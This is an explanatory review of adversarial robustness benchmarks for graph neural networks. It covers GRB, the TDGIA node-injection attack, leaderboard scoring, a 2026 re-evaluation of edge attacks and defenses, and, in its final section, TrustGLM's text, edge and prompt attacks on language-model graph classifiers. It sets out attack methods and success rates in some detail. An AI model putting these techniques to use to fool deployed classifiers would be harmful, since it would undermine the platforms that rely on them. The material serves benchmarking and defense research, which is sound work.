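Zheng and colleagues presented the Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB) at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. GRB provides five prepared datasets, one set of rules for attackers and defenders, shared code, and public leaderboards with a common score.

### The rules for attackers and defenders

GRB's standard test is a black-box evasion attack in an inductive setting. Zheng and colleagues justify each choice with the example of an online platform. The platform trains its model on users it has authenticated, so the training data are clean and attacks come only later (evasion). The model then has to classify users who joined after training (inductive). Neither the attacker nor the defender knows which method the other is using (black-box).

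The attacker sees the whole graph and every label except those of the test nodes. The defender sees only the training and validation nodes until the test begins, then receives the altered graph without being told which parts are malicious. The defender may use any method within these limits.

The benchmark has one scenario for edge modification and one for node injection. In the injection scenario, the new nodes' features must stay within the range found in the real data, because a defender could easily filter out nodes with features outside it.

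An example in GRB's documentation shows that injecting a few nodes can greatly change the links of the papers under attack. The attacker may add 20 papers, with up to 20 links each, to GRB's version of Cora, which has 2,680 papers. The targets are the roughly 268 test papers with the fewest links, so the 400 new links amount to about 1.5 per target. Because the targets have so few links, some may end up with more false links than genuine ones.

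### Five datasets and three levels of difficulty

GRB's largest dataset has about 246 times as many nodes as its smallest. The graphs also differ in what their nodes and edges represent and in how many links a node typically has.

| Dataset | Nodes | Number of nodes | Number of edges | Average links per node | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | papers | 2,680 | 5,148 | 3.8 | 7 |
| grb-citeseer | papers | 3,191 | 4,172 | 2.6 | 6 |
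| grb-flickr | images | 89,250 | 449,878 | 10.1 | 7 |
| grb-reddit | posts | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 99.6 | 41 |
| grb-aminer | papers | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 8.7 | 18 |

The grb-cora and grb-citeseer datasets are revised versions of Cora and Citeseer. In the usual versions, each feature records whether a paper contains a certain word, so it is either 0 or 1. GRB uses continuous numbers instead, which lets an attacker adjust the features of injected papers gradually. Results on grb-cora are therefore not comparable with results on Cora.

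Continuous features create a problem for the rule that injected features must stay within the real range. In the Flickr data, the raw values run from about −0.9 to 270, although most are close to zero. One extreme image would entitle the attacker to give every injected node a value of 270, which could dominate the average over a node's neighbours. Zheng and colleagues therefore compress all the features:

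$$x' = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\Big(\frac{x - \mu}{s}\Big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the features and $s$ their standard deviation. A value one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.5, and a value 270 standard deviations above it becomes 0.998. The most extreme value an attacker can use is then only about twice a fairly ordinary one.

GRB also divides the test nodes by how hard they are to attack. It ranks all the nodes by their number of links and leaves the top and bottom 5% out of the test sets, because the most-linked nodes are too hard to attack and the least-linked too easy. It then splits the rest into three equal groups and draws a test set from each, with each set containing 10% of the graph's nodes. The easy set, meaning easy for the attacker, comes from the group with the fewest links, and the hard set from the group with the most. A fourth set combines all three. The remaining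 nodes are used for training (60% of the graph) and validation (10%).

Separate test sets show whether an attack works only on nodes with few links. On a single random test set, an attack that changes the predicted labels of most papers with one link and none with twenty could get the same score as one that changes a moderate share of both. The difference would matter a lot to a defender whose important customers all have many links.

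### How TDGIA works

The Topological Defective Graph Injection Attack (TDGIA) did the most damage of the injection attacks in the results below. Zou and colleagues published it a few months before GRB, and several people worked on both, including Qinkai Zheng and Xu Zou.

An injection attack has to decide where to attach the new nodes and what features to give them. TDGIA makes these decisions in turn:

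1. It attaches a batch of new nodes to the target nodes that an extra link would affect most, which are mainly those with few links.
2. It adjusts the features of the new nodes, following the gradient on a surrogate model, until the surrogate misclassifies as many targets as possible.
3. It repeats both steps with the next batch until the budget runs out.

In GRB's example, each batch contains a fifth of the budget, or four papers.

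In the invented citation graph, the first step matters because an attacker with five links to hostile papers can flip either five papers like P, which has two neighbours, or one like Q, which has twenty. An injected paper with 20 links needs one set of features that harms all 20 neighbours, so the second step optimises those features against all of them together.

For that step, TDGIA replaces cross-entropy with a loss that the attacker tries to lower:

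$$\text{loss} = \sum_{v} \max\big(r + \ln p_v,\; 0\big)^2$$

The sum runs over the target nodes, $p_v$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct class of node $v$, and $r$ is a setting. If $r$ is 4, a target with a probability of 50% contributes 10.9 to the loss, one with 10% contributes 2.9, and one below 1.8% contributes nothing. The attack therefore stops spending effort on targets that it has already fooled thoroughly. Cross-entropy doesn't stop, a fault that Geisler and colleagues corrected with the tanh margin. Unlike the tanh margin, this loss keeps pushing $p_v$ down for some time after a prediction has flipped. That may be useful in a transfer attack, because the real model could still correctly classify a target that the surrogate barely misclassifies.

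Zou and colleagues also prove that a GNN is vulnerable to node injection if its predictions depend at all on the graph's structure. A model that ignores structure, such as an MLP, gives two nodes with the same features the same prediction wherever they are in the graph. The proof shows that a harmful injection exists, but not how many nodes it requires. In their experiments on the KDD Cup graph, the attacker injected one node for every hundred targets.

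### What the leaderboard showed

The grb-aminer dataset is the KDD Cup graph with new test sets. The two graph attention networks (GATs) compared earlier come from its leaderboard. TDGIA lowered the ordinary GAT's accuracy by 11.39 percentage points and the adversarially trained GAT's by only 0.24 points.

The adversarially trained GAT, which was trained on graphs that already contained injected malicious nodes, kept a striking 67.69% accuracy under TDGIA. But TDGIA computed its changes on a surrogate model, so this figure is only an upper bound on the GAT's worst-case accuracy. An attacker who optimised the injected nodes directly against the GAT might lower its accuracy much further.

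GRB's code can already run this stronger test, although the leaderboard's rules allow only black-box attacks. In one of the documentation's examples, a user trains a GCN and passes that same model to TDGIA, which then uses the model's gradients in its attack.

A much simpler defense also did well. Layer normalisation, a standard component of neural networks, rescales each node's vector so that its entries have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one:

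$$\text{LN}(h) = \frac{h - \text{mean}(h)}{\text{std}(h)}$$

Zheng and colleagues apply normalisation to the input features and between the layers of a GNN. Suppose a genuine paper has the features (1, −1) and an injected paper has (10, −10). The injected paper would count ten times as much in a plain average, but normalisation turns both into (1, −1). An attacker can still choose the direction of the injected features but gains nothing by making them larger.

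Layer normalisation adds little computation and works with almost any GNN, so it is a good baseline for more elaborate defenses. If a new defense includes layer normalisation and the undefended model it is compared with doesn't, some of the apparent gain may come from the normalisation.

The ranking of the defenses also changed from one dataset to another. A defense tested only on grb-cora may rank differently on a graph such as grb-reddit, whose nodes have about 26 times as many links on average, which is a good reason to use all five datasets.

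### Which number should decide the ranking?

A leaderboard has to turn each defense's results against several attacks into a single number. Carlini had criticised DEEPSEC for using the average, which lets weak attacks hide the effect of a strong one. GRB reports the average, the average over the three most damaging attacks, and a weighted score. For the weighted score, it sorts the accuracies $s_1, \dots, s_n$ from the lowest to the highest, so that the strongest attack comes first:

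$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/j^2}$$

Suppose a defense has accuracies of 40%, 60% and 65% against three attacks. The raw weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, and dividing them by their sum gives 73.5%, 18.4% and 8.2%. The weighted score is 45.7%, while the mean is 55% and the worst case is 40%.

The strongest attack has at least $6/\pi^2$ (about 61%) of the weight, however many attacks the benchmark includes, because the sum of $1/j^2$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$. This removes most of the problem with DEEPSEC's average. A defense that keeps 90% accuracy against nine weak attacks and 0% against a strong one has a mean accuracy of 81%, but a weighted score of only 32%. Adding more of these weak attacks could never raise that score above about 35%.

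But the weighted score can still rank two defenses in the wrong order, and it can change even when the worst case stays the same. The table compares the defense above (A) with a second one (B) and shows how A's numbers change when the benchmark adds a fourth attack.

| Defense | Accuracies (%) | Mean | Weighted score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 60, 65 | 55.0 | 45.7 | 40 |
| B | 42, 43, 44 | 43.0 | 42.3 | 42 |
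| A, with another weak attack | 40, 60, 65, 70 | 58.8 | 46.8 | 40 |
| A, with a copy of the strongest attack | 40, 40, 60, 65 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 40 |

The weighted score ranks A above B, although an attacker who can choose among the three attacks does more damage to A. Adding a copy of the strongest attack as a fourth lowers A's score by three points, even though it exposes no new weakness.

There is a case for giving the weaker attacks some weight in a black-box test, because an attacker who doesn't know the defense may not know which attack works best against it. The platform might therefore face any of them. The strongest attack on the list is also not the strongest possible, and a defense that withstands many different attacks seems less likely to have done well only because one attack happened to suit it poorly.

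The weights depend only on the order of the results, not on how likely attackers are to use each method, which weakens the first argument. GRB's rules also let attackers send the model a limited number of queries, which could help them pick the best attack. The worst case is therefore the better basis for the ranking. The other results are still worth publishing, since they show whether a defense has one weak point or many.

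The worst case here means the lowest accuracy under any single attack, since a shared budget rules out AutoAttack's way of combining attacks.

Zheng and colleagues rank attacks with the same formula but sort the accuracies in the opposite direction, which gives the most weight to the most robust defense. An attack that breaks only undefended models therefore scores poorly.

### Objections to the test

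The most serious objection to GRB is that its leaderboards rely on transfer attacks. They do so because attackers rarely know a platform's model, which is true of many platforms. But Mujkanovic and colleagues found that defenses scored about 40% lower against attacks designed for them, so a high rank on GRB may mean only that nobody has designed an attack for that defense.

Later work on GRB's own datasets suggests that even a black-box attacker can do far more damage than TDGIA. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, introduced QUGIA, which queries the model under attack instead of training a surrogate. To make each injected node, QUGIA copies the target node and changes a fixed number of the copy's features. It then links the copy to the target and some of the target's neighbours, so the false links join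 similar nodes.

Liu and colleagues compared QUGIA with TDGIA on three undefended GNNs and on three defended ones, including GNNGuard, which gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes. They also tested TDGIA with an extra term that Yongqiang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022 to preserve homophily. The table shows the averages (%) when the attacker could add 5% more nodes. Higher numbers mean the models withstood the attack better.

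| Attack | grb-cora, undefended | grb-cora, defended | grb-citeseer, undefended | grb-citeseer, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 87.4 | 98.9 | 89.1 | 99.6 |
| TDGIA, preserving homophily | 92.9 | 90.2 | 93.0 | 92.1 |
| QUGIA | 76.5 | 74.2 | 79.7 | 79.9 |

These figures are probably percentages of only the nodes that each model had classified correctly before the attack. Liu and colleagues describe them as accuracies, but they are too high for that. They reach 99.9% on ogbn-arxiv, where ordinary GNNs classify only about 72% of the clean test papers correctly.

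The defenses look almost perfect against TDGIA but give no clear advantage against the other two attacks, under which the defended models did slightly worse than the undefended ones on grb-cora. TDGIA failed against the defenses even though its surrogate had the same architecture as the model under attack. A leaderboard on which TDGIA is the strongest attack would therefore greatly overrate defenses that filter out dissimilar neighbours.

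GRB's rules do not prevent its maintainers from correcting this. QUGIA is an inductive, black-box evasion attack, and GRB allows queries, although its query limit might be too low for QUGIA. The maintainers could add such attacks to the leaderboard as they appear, as RobustBench does with adaptive attacks. A ranking based on old attacks becomes less reliable each year that no new ones are added.

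Ngo and colleagues raise three other objections, about situations that GRB leaves out. First, it has no targeted attacks, which they consider harder to detect in real systems. A targeted attack, such as a fraudster disguising a single account, would also barely change GRB's score even if it succeeded. The combined test set of grb-aminer has about 198,000 papers, so flipping the prediction for one of them changes accuracy by 0.0005 percentage points.

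Second, GRB has no poisoning attacks, because it assumes the platform trains its model on trusted data. That assumption is reasonable for a company that checks each user's identity before training, but not for one that trains on whatever its users have posted. The model may also need retraining, and by then the training data could include the attacker's fake accounts.

Third, GRB doesn't distinguish between graphs with homophily, where linked nodes are usually similar, and graphs with heterophily, where they usually differ. This matters for defenses such as GNNGuard, because suppressing links between dissimilar nodes would also suppress genuine links in a graph with heterophily. Separate results would show whether a defense works only on graphs with homophily.

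The leaderboards also cover only node classification. Zheng and colleagues added code for graph classification in September 2021, but that task would need differently designed budgets and difficulty levels. Each molecule, for example, is a separate graph with its own budget, much like an image, and ranking nodes by their number of links does not measure how hard a molecule is to attack.

Ngo and colleagues' benchmark fills the first three gaps but not the one left by transfer attacks. They too exclude attacks tailored to each defense's core mechanism, arguing that in practice attackers and defenders don't know each other's methods.

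### Did GRB become the standard?

GRB's submission process is more like RobustBench's than OGB's. Researchers submit a new attack, defense or GNN through an online form, and Zheng and colleagues promise to verify the result within a week. They also published the altered graphs, the trained models and a script for reproducing each leaderboard. A researcher could therefore test a new defense on the altered graphs without rerunning the attacks.

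The project shows few signs of activity after its launch. Its news list has an entry every week or two in August and September 2021 and ends on 8 November 2021, when the final paper came out. No entry mentions a submission from outside the team, although the maintainers could have added some to the leaderboards without announcing them.

The code had a little more upkeep. The repository of Zheng and colleagues was last changed on 6 November 2023, according to a software index that last checked it in December 2024. At that check, it had 91 stars (users' bookmarks) and 17 forks (copies made by other developers). The listed version was still 0.1.0, which requires an exact release of PyTorch from March 2021, so anyone who wants to test a recent GNN with GRB may first have to get GRB's code working with newer software.

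Recent papers have used parts of GRB but seldom the whole test. Liu and colleagues come closest, using two of its datasets and its inductive black-box setting. But they set their own budgets and added the usual versions of Cora and Citeseer, as well as PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. On grb-cora, their largest budget is 134 new papers with about four links each, while GRB's example allows 20 papers with 20 links each, so their grb-cora results cannot be added directly to GRB's leaderboard.

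TDGIA has been adopted more widely than the benchmark. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) uses it as a baseline, but on the older versions of Cora, Citeseer, Cora-ML and PubMed. All four models under attack are undefended, and the attacker may add only one node with one link for each target. This limit leaves little room for TDGIA's main strengths, choosing among many targets and making one injected node harm several of them.

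Other papers don't use GRB's datasets. *LiSA* (2025), which attacks GNNs by injecting small subgraphs, uses Cora, PubMed, two Amazon product graphs and a web page graph. Song and colleagues test their defense on Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer in their November 2026 paper on GPromptShield. They took some of their attacks from Mujkanovic and colleagues' published set of 2,700 altered graphs, and set budgets of 25% or 50% for the others.

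Four papers are too few to measure how often researchers use GRB, but they show that authors in 2025 and 2026 could still choose their own datasets and budgets. All four use the ordinary version of Cora, and only Liu and colleagues also use GRB's version.

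## What did the 2026 re-evaluation of attacks and defenses find?

In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published the results of 453,461 training runs on six datasets. They wanted to cover the targeted attacks, poisoning and graphs with heterophily that GRB leaves out. They re-tested six published attacks: Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA (which uses only the part of the graph around its target) and GOttack (which searches fewer candidate edges than Nettack). They added a very simple attack of their own as a baseline.

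The models under attack were four ordinary GNNs (GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA) and nine defenses. Mujkanovic and colleagues had already tested four of the nine with adaptive attacks: Jaccard-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and RGCN. The other five are GARNET, GCORN, NoisyGNN, ElasticGNN and RUNG. (The abstract mentions eight defenses, but the tables have nine.)

Four of the study's five authors had also developed GOttack, so they had an interest in the outcome. But they list the faults of GOttack's original tests along with everyone else's, and Nettack did better than GOttack overall.

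### How the tests worked

In this gray-box setting, the attacker computes the published attacks on a surrogate, which is a GCN for five of them and a simplified GCN for SGA. On the five smaller graphs, each test has the same steps:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Do this five times.
2. For each split, train the model with many combinations of settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the clean validation nodes. For a GCN, there are 2,187 combinations.
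3. Train the model three times with the chosen settings.
4. Pick 50 targets from the test nodes that the trained model classifies correctly.
5. Attack each target separately with one to five edge changes, and check whether its prediction is now wrong. In a poisoning test, retrain the model on the altered graph first.

Ngo and colleagues report the share of the 750 attacks (5 × 3 × 50) that succeeded, which they call the misclassification rate. Choosing the settings took 354,501 of the training runs, or 78%.

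Small differences between attacks still mean little. When each attack could poison one edge of a target on Cora, Nettack succeeded against a GCN 33.47% of the time and GOttack 33.33%, a difference of one target in 750. The rates varied by several points between runs. Ngo and colleagues often count how many settings each attack won, which treats this difference as a win for Nettack.

### Which nodes to attack

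Most earlier studies chose their targets the way the Nettack paper did: the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 random ones. In a sparse citation graph, few of these 40 nodes have many links. Ngo and colleagues instead took ten nodes with the most links, ten with the fewest, ten with the highest margins, ten with the lowest, and ten at random.

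The nodes with the most links were much harder to attack. In poisoning tests on the three citation graphs, only 5% to 28% of attacks on them succeeded, even though the models had no defense. The table shows how the success rate (%) fell as the number of links rose. Its figures come from evasion tests on the four ordinary GNNs and are averaged over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD.

| Links | Cora | Citeseer |
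|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

Choosing some targets by their number of links lowered the attacks' success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average, with the largest drops on PubMed. With two changes, PR-BCD fooled a GCN on 36.5% of the new targets, compared with about 63% of targets chosen by margin and at random.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that studies which ignore how many links a node has systematically overstate both the power of attacks and the fragility of GNNs. This is true for anyone who mainly cares about well-connected nodes, but the new selection of targets is not representative either. The ten most-linked papers make up a fifth of the targets but less than 1% of Cora's roughly 2,166 test papers. The random targets alone give a better estimate for a typical paper, and separate results for each group are more useful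 than any average across the groups.

The fixed budget also partly explains the pattern. Mujkanovic and colleagues let the budget grow with the number of links and found well-connected papers about as easy to flip as others.

### Tuning the model under attack

Many earlier studies attacked models whose fixed settings had not been tuned for the dataset. To measure the effect, Ngo and colleagues ran the same attacks on tuned and untuned versions of the four ordinary GNNs. The success rates differed by 5.2 points on average.

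On Cora and Citeseer, tuning usually made the models easier to attack. In poisoning tests on GIN, SGA's success rate was 15.3 points higher on average against tuned models. On PubMed, tuning sometimes made models harder to attack. With five changes, Nettack's poisoning succeeded on 42.3% of targets for a tuned GraphSAGE, compared with 60.8% for an untuned one. A study that skips tuning can therefore overstate or understate a model's robustness.

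The 2026 re-evaluation tunes only for clean accuracy. This is realistic for a company that has not thought about attacks, but someone who installs a defense presumably has. The procedure could easily miss the more robust settings that Mujkanovic and colleagues had looked for, so some of the defenses may be better than their scores suggest.

### Nettack and PR-BCD on unfamiliar models

Although Nettack is an older attack that uses greedy search, it was the most successful attack on the citation graphs. With two to five changes, it ranked first in 36 of 48 evasion settings against the ordinary GNNs. PR-BCD has a better search method, but it consistently beat Nettack only when the target model was a GCN, the same architecture as PR-BCD's surrogate model. The table shows success rates (%) on Cora in evasion tests with two changes.

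| Model under attack | PR-BCD | Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 53.9 | 49.6 |
| GIN | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| PNA | 43.1 | 49.9 |

PR-BCD may have found changes that exploit peculiarities of the GCN, which would make them less harmful to other models. This ranking measures how well attacks transfer, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that greedy attacks are relatively weak when the attacker can target the model directly.

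### An attack that is almost random

The baseline, L1D-RND, uses neither a surrogate nor gradients. For each change, it adds or removes a link with equal probability. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not yet neighbours of the target and connects the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the most influential one. A neighbour's influence is the sum of the absolute feature values of that neighbour and all nodes linked to it, so well-connected neighbours tend to score highly.

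L1D-RND took 0.17 seconds to attack 50 papers in Cora with one change per target, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD. On the citation graphs, it was the weakest of the seven attacks against ordinary GNNs. But Ngo and colleagues report that it ranked first against defended models in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings.

Those 45 settings cover only three of the nine defenses. L1D-RND came first in 13 of 15 evasion settings against GRAND, so most of the 19 wins probably came against that one defense. The next table shows how unusual GRAND is. It gives the percentage of targets that became misclassified on Cora in evasion tests with two changes, for the GCN and six of the defenses.

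| Model | Average over seven attacks | Most damaging attack | Name of that attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 12.2 | 13.3 | PR-BCD |
| RUNG | 23.5 | 28.4 | Nettack |
| GRAND | 25.7 | 63.5 | L1D-RND |
| ElasticGNN | 29.0 | 32.4 | FGA |
| Jaccard-GCN | 33.6 | 39.7 | GOttack |
| GCN, no defense | 44.9 | 53.9 | PR-BCD |
| RGCN | 46.5 | 58.0 | PR-BCD |

GRAND ranks third in this table by average result, and Ngo and colleagues call it the second-best defense on the citation graphs. It ranks last when each model is judged by the attack that damages it most, behind a GCN with no defense. This last ranking is the one that matters for security because, as Carlini argued about DEEPSEC, an attacker needs only one attack that works. Without the baseline attack, GRAND's worst result would have been 30.0%, and it would have looked like a good defense.

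The baseline attack's damage seems to come more from linking the target to well-connected nodes than from randomness. A version that only added links to these nodes often did better than the full attack, and the full attack beat a purely random one by 13.4 points on average against GRAND.

The six published attacks looked for changes that would fool a GCN or a similar model, so the results don't show that gradient attacks are no better than guesswork. A GCN gives a small weight to a link to a hub, a node with many links, so an attacker using a GCN as the surrogate has little reason to try hubs. An attacker who computed gradients on GRAND itself might well have found them. L1D-RND takes little compute and can reveal that a set of transfer attacks has missed something, so any new benchmark can include it.

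### Graphs with heterophily

Two of the six datasets, Chameleon and Squirrel, are networks of linked Wikipedia pages. *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that 28% of links in Chameleon and 24% in Squirrel join nodes of the same class, compared with 74% to 81% in the three citation graphs.

The ranking of the attacks changed completely on the Wikipedia graphs. The table shows success rates (%) against an ordinary GCN in evasion tests with one change.

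| Attack | Cora | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 44.0 | 47.7 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 23.5 | 13.3 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 21.9 | 24.9 |

On Cora, the six published attacks were within six points of each other. On Squirrel they ranged from 2% to 70%, and Nettack, the best attack on the citation graphs, hardly worked. GOttack, which scores candidate edges in much the same way as Nettack, also did badly. Nettack would have ranked first in a benchmark with only citation graphs, but a model tested with it on a graph like Squirrel would have appeared almost perfectly robust.

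These results also complicate the finding about well-connected nodes. Squirrel has about 42 edges for every page, while Cora has about two for every paper, yet a single change flipped most of the targets in Squirrel. Having many neighbours protects a node only if they largely agree. In the invented citation graph, paper Q had twenty neighbours with scores of +1, and it took five hostile links to flip it. If ten of the twenty had scores of −1, the total, including Q's own score, would be 1 instead of 21, and one link to a paper with a score of −5 would make it negative.

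### A defense that deletes every edge

On Chameleon, none of the seven attacks changed any of GNNGuard's predictions, at any budget, whether applied before or after training. Ngo and colleagues explain that GNNGuard's filter for dissimilar neighbours had removed every edge in the graph, so the attacks, which changed only edges, had no effect.

The misclassification rate does not reflect this drawback, because it is measured only on nodes that the model already classifies correctly. For example, a model that gives every page in Chameleon the same label might be right about a fifth of the time, since there are five classes. The tester would pick 50 targets from that fifth, and no attack would ever change a prediction, so this useless model would also have a misclassification rate of zero, the best possible score.

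*Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* reports 46.7% accuracy on Chameleon for an MLP. GNNGuard without edges is probably about as accurate. The score that Mujkanovic and colleagues used would have exposed the problem, because it gives no credit to a defense that is no more accurate than an MLP.

The same ambiguity affects other defenses. In evasion tests on the two Wikipedia graphs, changing one edge fooled RUNG on an average of about 1.5% of targets and GRAND on 3.3%. In their main text, Ngo and colleagues take such low rates as a sign that defenses work better under heterophily, and they call RUNG the best defense there. In an appendix, they describe the same rates as the collapse of defenses that depend on homophily. Either could be true, depending on how accurate these models are on the clean graph and how much they still use the edges.

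Some entries look more like technical faults. On Squirrel, five of the seven attacks fooled GNNGuard on exactly 35.73% of targets with one, two or three changes, both before and after training. On PubMed, FGA and PGD never fooled NoisyGNN, while Nettack with five changes fooled it 60.5% of the time. Rates that stay the same as the number of changes grows, or zeros beside such a high rate, are a reason to check the code before drawing conclusions about the defense.

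### Duplicate pages in Chameleon and Squirrel

Before the 2026 study, *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov and colleagues, 2023) had already found large numbers of duplicate nodes in both Wikipedia graphs. If one copy of a page is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model can classify the test copy correctly by memorizing the training copy. Removing the duplicates drastically changed the models' relative performance.

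Ngo and colleagues used versions of Chameleon with 2,277 nodes and Squirrel with 5,201, the sizes of the original graphs. The cleaned version of Squirrel has 2,223 nodes, according to *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024), so cleaning removes more than half of the graph's nodes. The original versions are still in common use. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) calls their splits standard and uses them for its main results, though it also reports results on the cleaned graphs.

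Duplicates could make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is. A model that recognises a page by its features may keep the right answer however the attacker changes the links, but one that relies on the links may get the page wrong after a single change.

Cleaning also weakens the case for using a GNN on these graphs. On the cleaned Squirrel, *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* reports 37.3% accuracy for a GCN and 38.3% for an MLP, which ignores edges, so a defense that deleted every edge would not reduce a GCN user's accuracy. Some newer GNNs do better. In *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation*, GREAD reached 41.0%, compared with 34.8% for a GCN.

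Nettack's collapse is probably too large to be due to duplicates alone. But all the evidence about heterophily in the 2026 study comes from two similar graphs with the same fault. Platonov and colleagues published several new heterophilous datasets as replacements, and repeating the tests on those would be the obvious check.

### Adaptive attacks and certificates

GNNGuard was also the best defense on the citation graphs, where it did not delete everything. With one change, attacks succeeded against it only 5.0% of the time in evasion tests and 5.9% in poisoning tests. Yet Mujkanovic and colleagues had already weakened it with adaptive attacks.

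The two results are compatible, because none of the seven attacks in the 2026 tests takes GNNGuard's rule into account. These attacks often link a target to a paper with different features, and GNNGuard suppresses such links. GNNGuard's first place therefore shows only that it stops attackers who don't know about it.

Ngo and colleagues left out attacks tailored to each defense because they considered them unrealistic in practice. As a partial test of such attacks, they computed PR-BCD directly on two defended models, ElasticGNN and RGCN, instead of on a surrogate. The results differed only marginally, and they considered the surrogate version an adequate baseline.

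In evasion tests against RGCN on Cora with two changes, PR-BCD succeeded on 49.3% of targets when it had access to RGCN itself and on 58.0% when it used a GCN as a surrogate. The attack with direct access was weaker at all five budgets. Under the 2019 checklist for image classifiers, such a result is a warning sign. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a well-designed adaptive attack would do.

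The benchmark omits certificates because most of the nine defenses come without code for computing them, and Ngo and colleagues judged a fair comparison infeasible. Randomized smoothing could have supplied certificates, but only for smoothed versions of the defenses and with a lot of computation. Without certificates or strong adaptive attacks, the benchmark cannot confirm that a defense is strong, though it can expose weak ones, as it did with GRAND.

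### Few methods could handle ogbn-arxiv

The sixth dataset was ogbn-arxiv, by far the largest. Ngo and colleagues set a limit of 120 hours and used graphics cards with 44 GB of memory. Only PR-BCD, SGA and L1D-RND finished, and only against GCN and GraphSAGE. The results come from a single data split and include none of the nine defenses.

FGA and PGD ran out of memory because they store a number for every pair of papers. Nettack fitted into memory but needed about 21 minutes to find one change for one target, so a run over 50 targets takes more than 17 hours even with the smallest budget. After a few seconds of training its surrogate, SGA took about half a second per target because it uses only a small neighbourhood of the graph.

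SGA was also the most successful of the three. In an evasion test with five changes, it made the GCN misclassify 58.7% of targets, compared with 39.3% for PR-BCD and 36.7% for L1D-RND. Against GraphSAGE, L1D-RND, an almost random baseline, beat PR-BCD in eight of ten settings. PR-BCD was designed for large graphs, but here its attacks had to transfer from a GCN to a different model, as they had on Cora.

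## How is robustness tested when graph nodes carry text?

The nodes in many of the graphs discussed so far have text as well as links. A paper has a title and an abstract, a product has a description, and a user has a profile. Researchers call a graph that includes this text a text-attributed graph. The standard version of Cora records only which words a paper contains, but newer versions include the text itself, so a language model can read it.

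### Encoder or classifier

A language model can encode each node's text as a list of numbers that a GNN uses as features. It can also be the classifier, in which case the prompt describes a paper and its neighbours and lists the possible topics, and the model's answer is taken as the prediction. Some systems, such as LLaGA, convert the paper and its neighbours into "graph tokens", lists of numbers that the language model receives along with the words of the prompt.

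The two designs have different weaknesses. If an attacker links paper P, the theory paper from the earlier example, to a paper on neural networks, a GNN mixes the new neighbour's features into P's, whatever encoder produced them. The link may not affect a language model that reads P's abstract. If the attacker rewrites the abstract instead, the GNN can still use P's two original neighbours, but the language model loses its main evidence.

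### No exchange rate between words and edges

An attacker on a text-attributed graph can change words, edges or the prompt, or inject new nodes with their own text. Edge changes and text changes have separate budgets, and nobody has a rule for converting one into the other. One false citation might be equivalent to one changed word or to a whole rewritten abstract. Whether text attacks appear to do more damage than edge attacks therefore depends on how much of each the tester allowed.

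Text also brings back the problem of the correct answer. A typo doesn't change a paper's topic, but a new abstract can.

As recently as July 2024, *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models(LLMs)* noted that nobody had tried the existing edge attacks on graph models built around language models.

### TrustGLM

*TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on three systems in which a language model makes the prediction: LLaGA, GraphPrompter and GraphTranslator. The attacks targeted text, edges and prompts. The study used six datasets (three citation graphs and three Amazon product graphs), but ran the text and edge attacks on four of them.

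The two text attacks, HLBB and TextHoaxer, search for wording as close as possible to the original that still changes the model's answer. On Cora, TextHoaxer succeeded on 46.77% of the papers that LLaGA had classified correctly, which reduced LLaGA's accuracy from 87.8% to 46.7%. The edge attacks were Nettack and PR-BCD. The table shows accuracy (%) under one attack of each kind.

| Model | Dataset | No attack | TextHoaxer (text) | Nettack (edges) |
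|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | Cora | 87.8 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| LLaGA | PubMed | 89.0 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| LLaGA | ogbn-products (part) | 73.1 | 45.7 | 30.2 |
| GraphPrompter | Cora | 67.7 | 41.5 | 60.5 |
| GraphPrompter | PubMed | 94.4 | 72.2 | 94.1 |
| GraphPrompter | ogbn-products (part) | 80.0 | 59.6 | 77.8 |

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues conclude that text attacks are the most effective across models. Text attacks did hurt GraphPrompter more than edge attacks did, but LLaGA lost more accuracy to Nettack on two of these three graphs. (GraphTranslator is hard to judge, because it classified only 24.5% of Cora's papers correctly before any attack.)

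The text and edge attacks also relied on different knowledge of the target model. The text attacks queried the model and adjusted the wording based on its outputs. The researchers considered this too resource-intensive for edges, so they computed the edge changes on a surrogate GCN. GraphPrompter's apparent resistance to edge attacks may be partly due to changes designed for a GCN transferring poorly to it.

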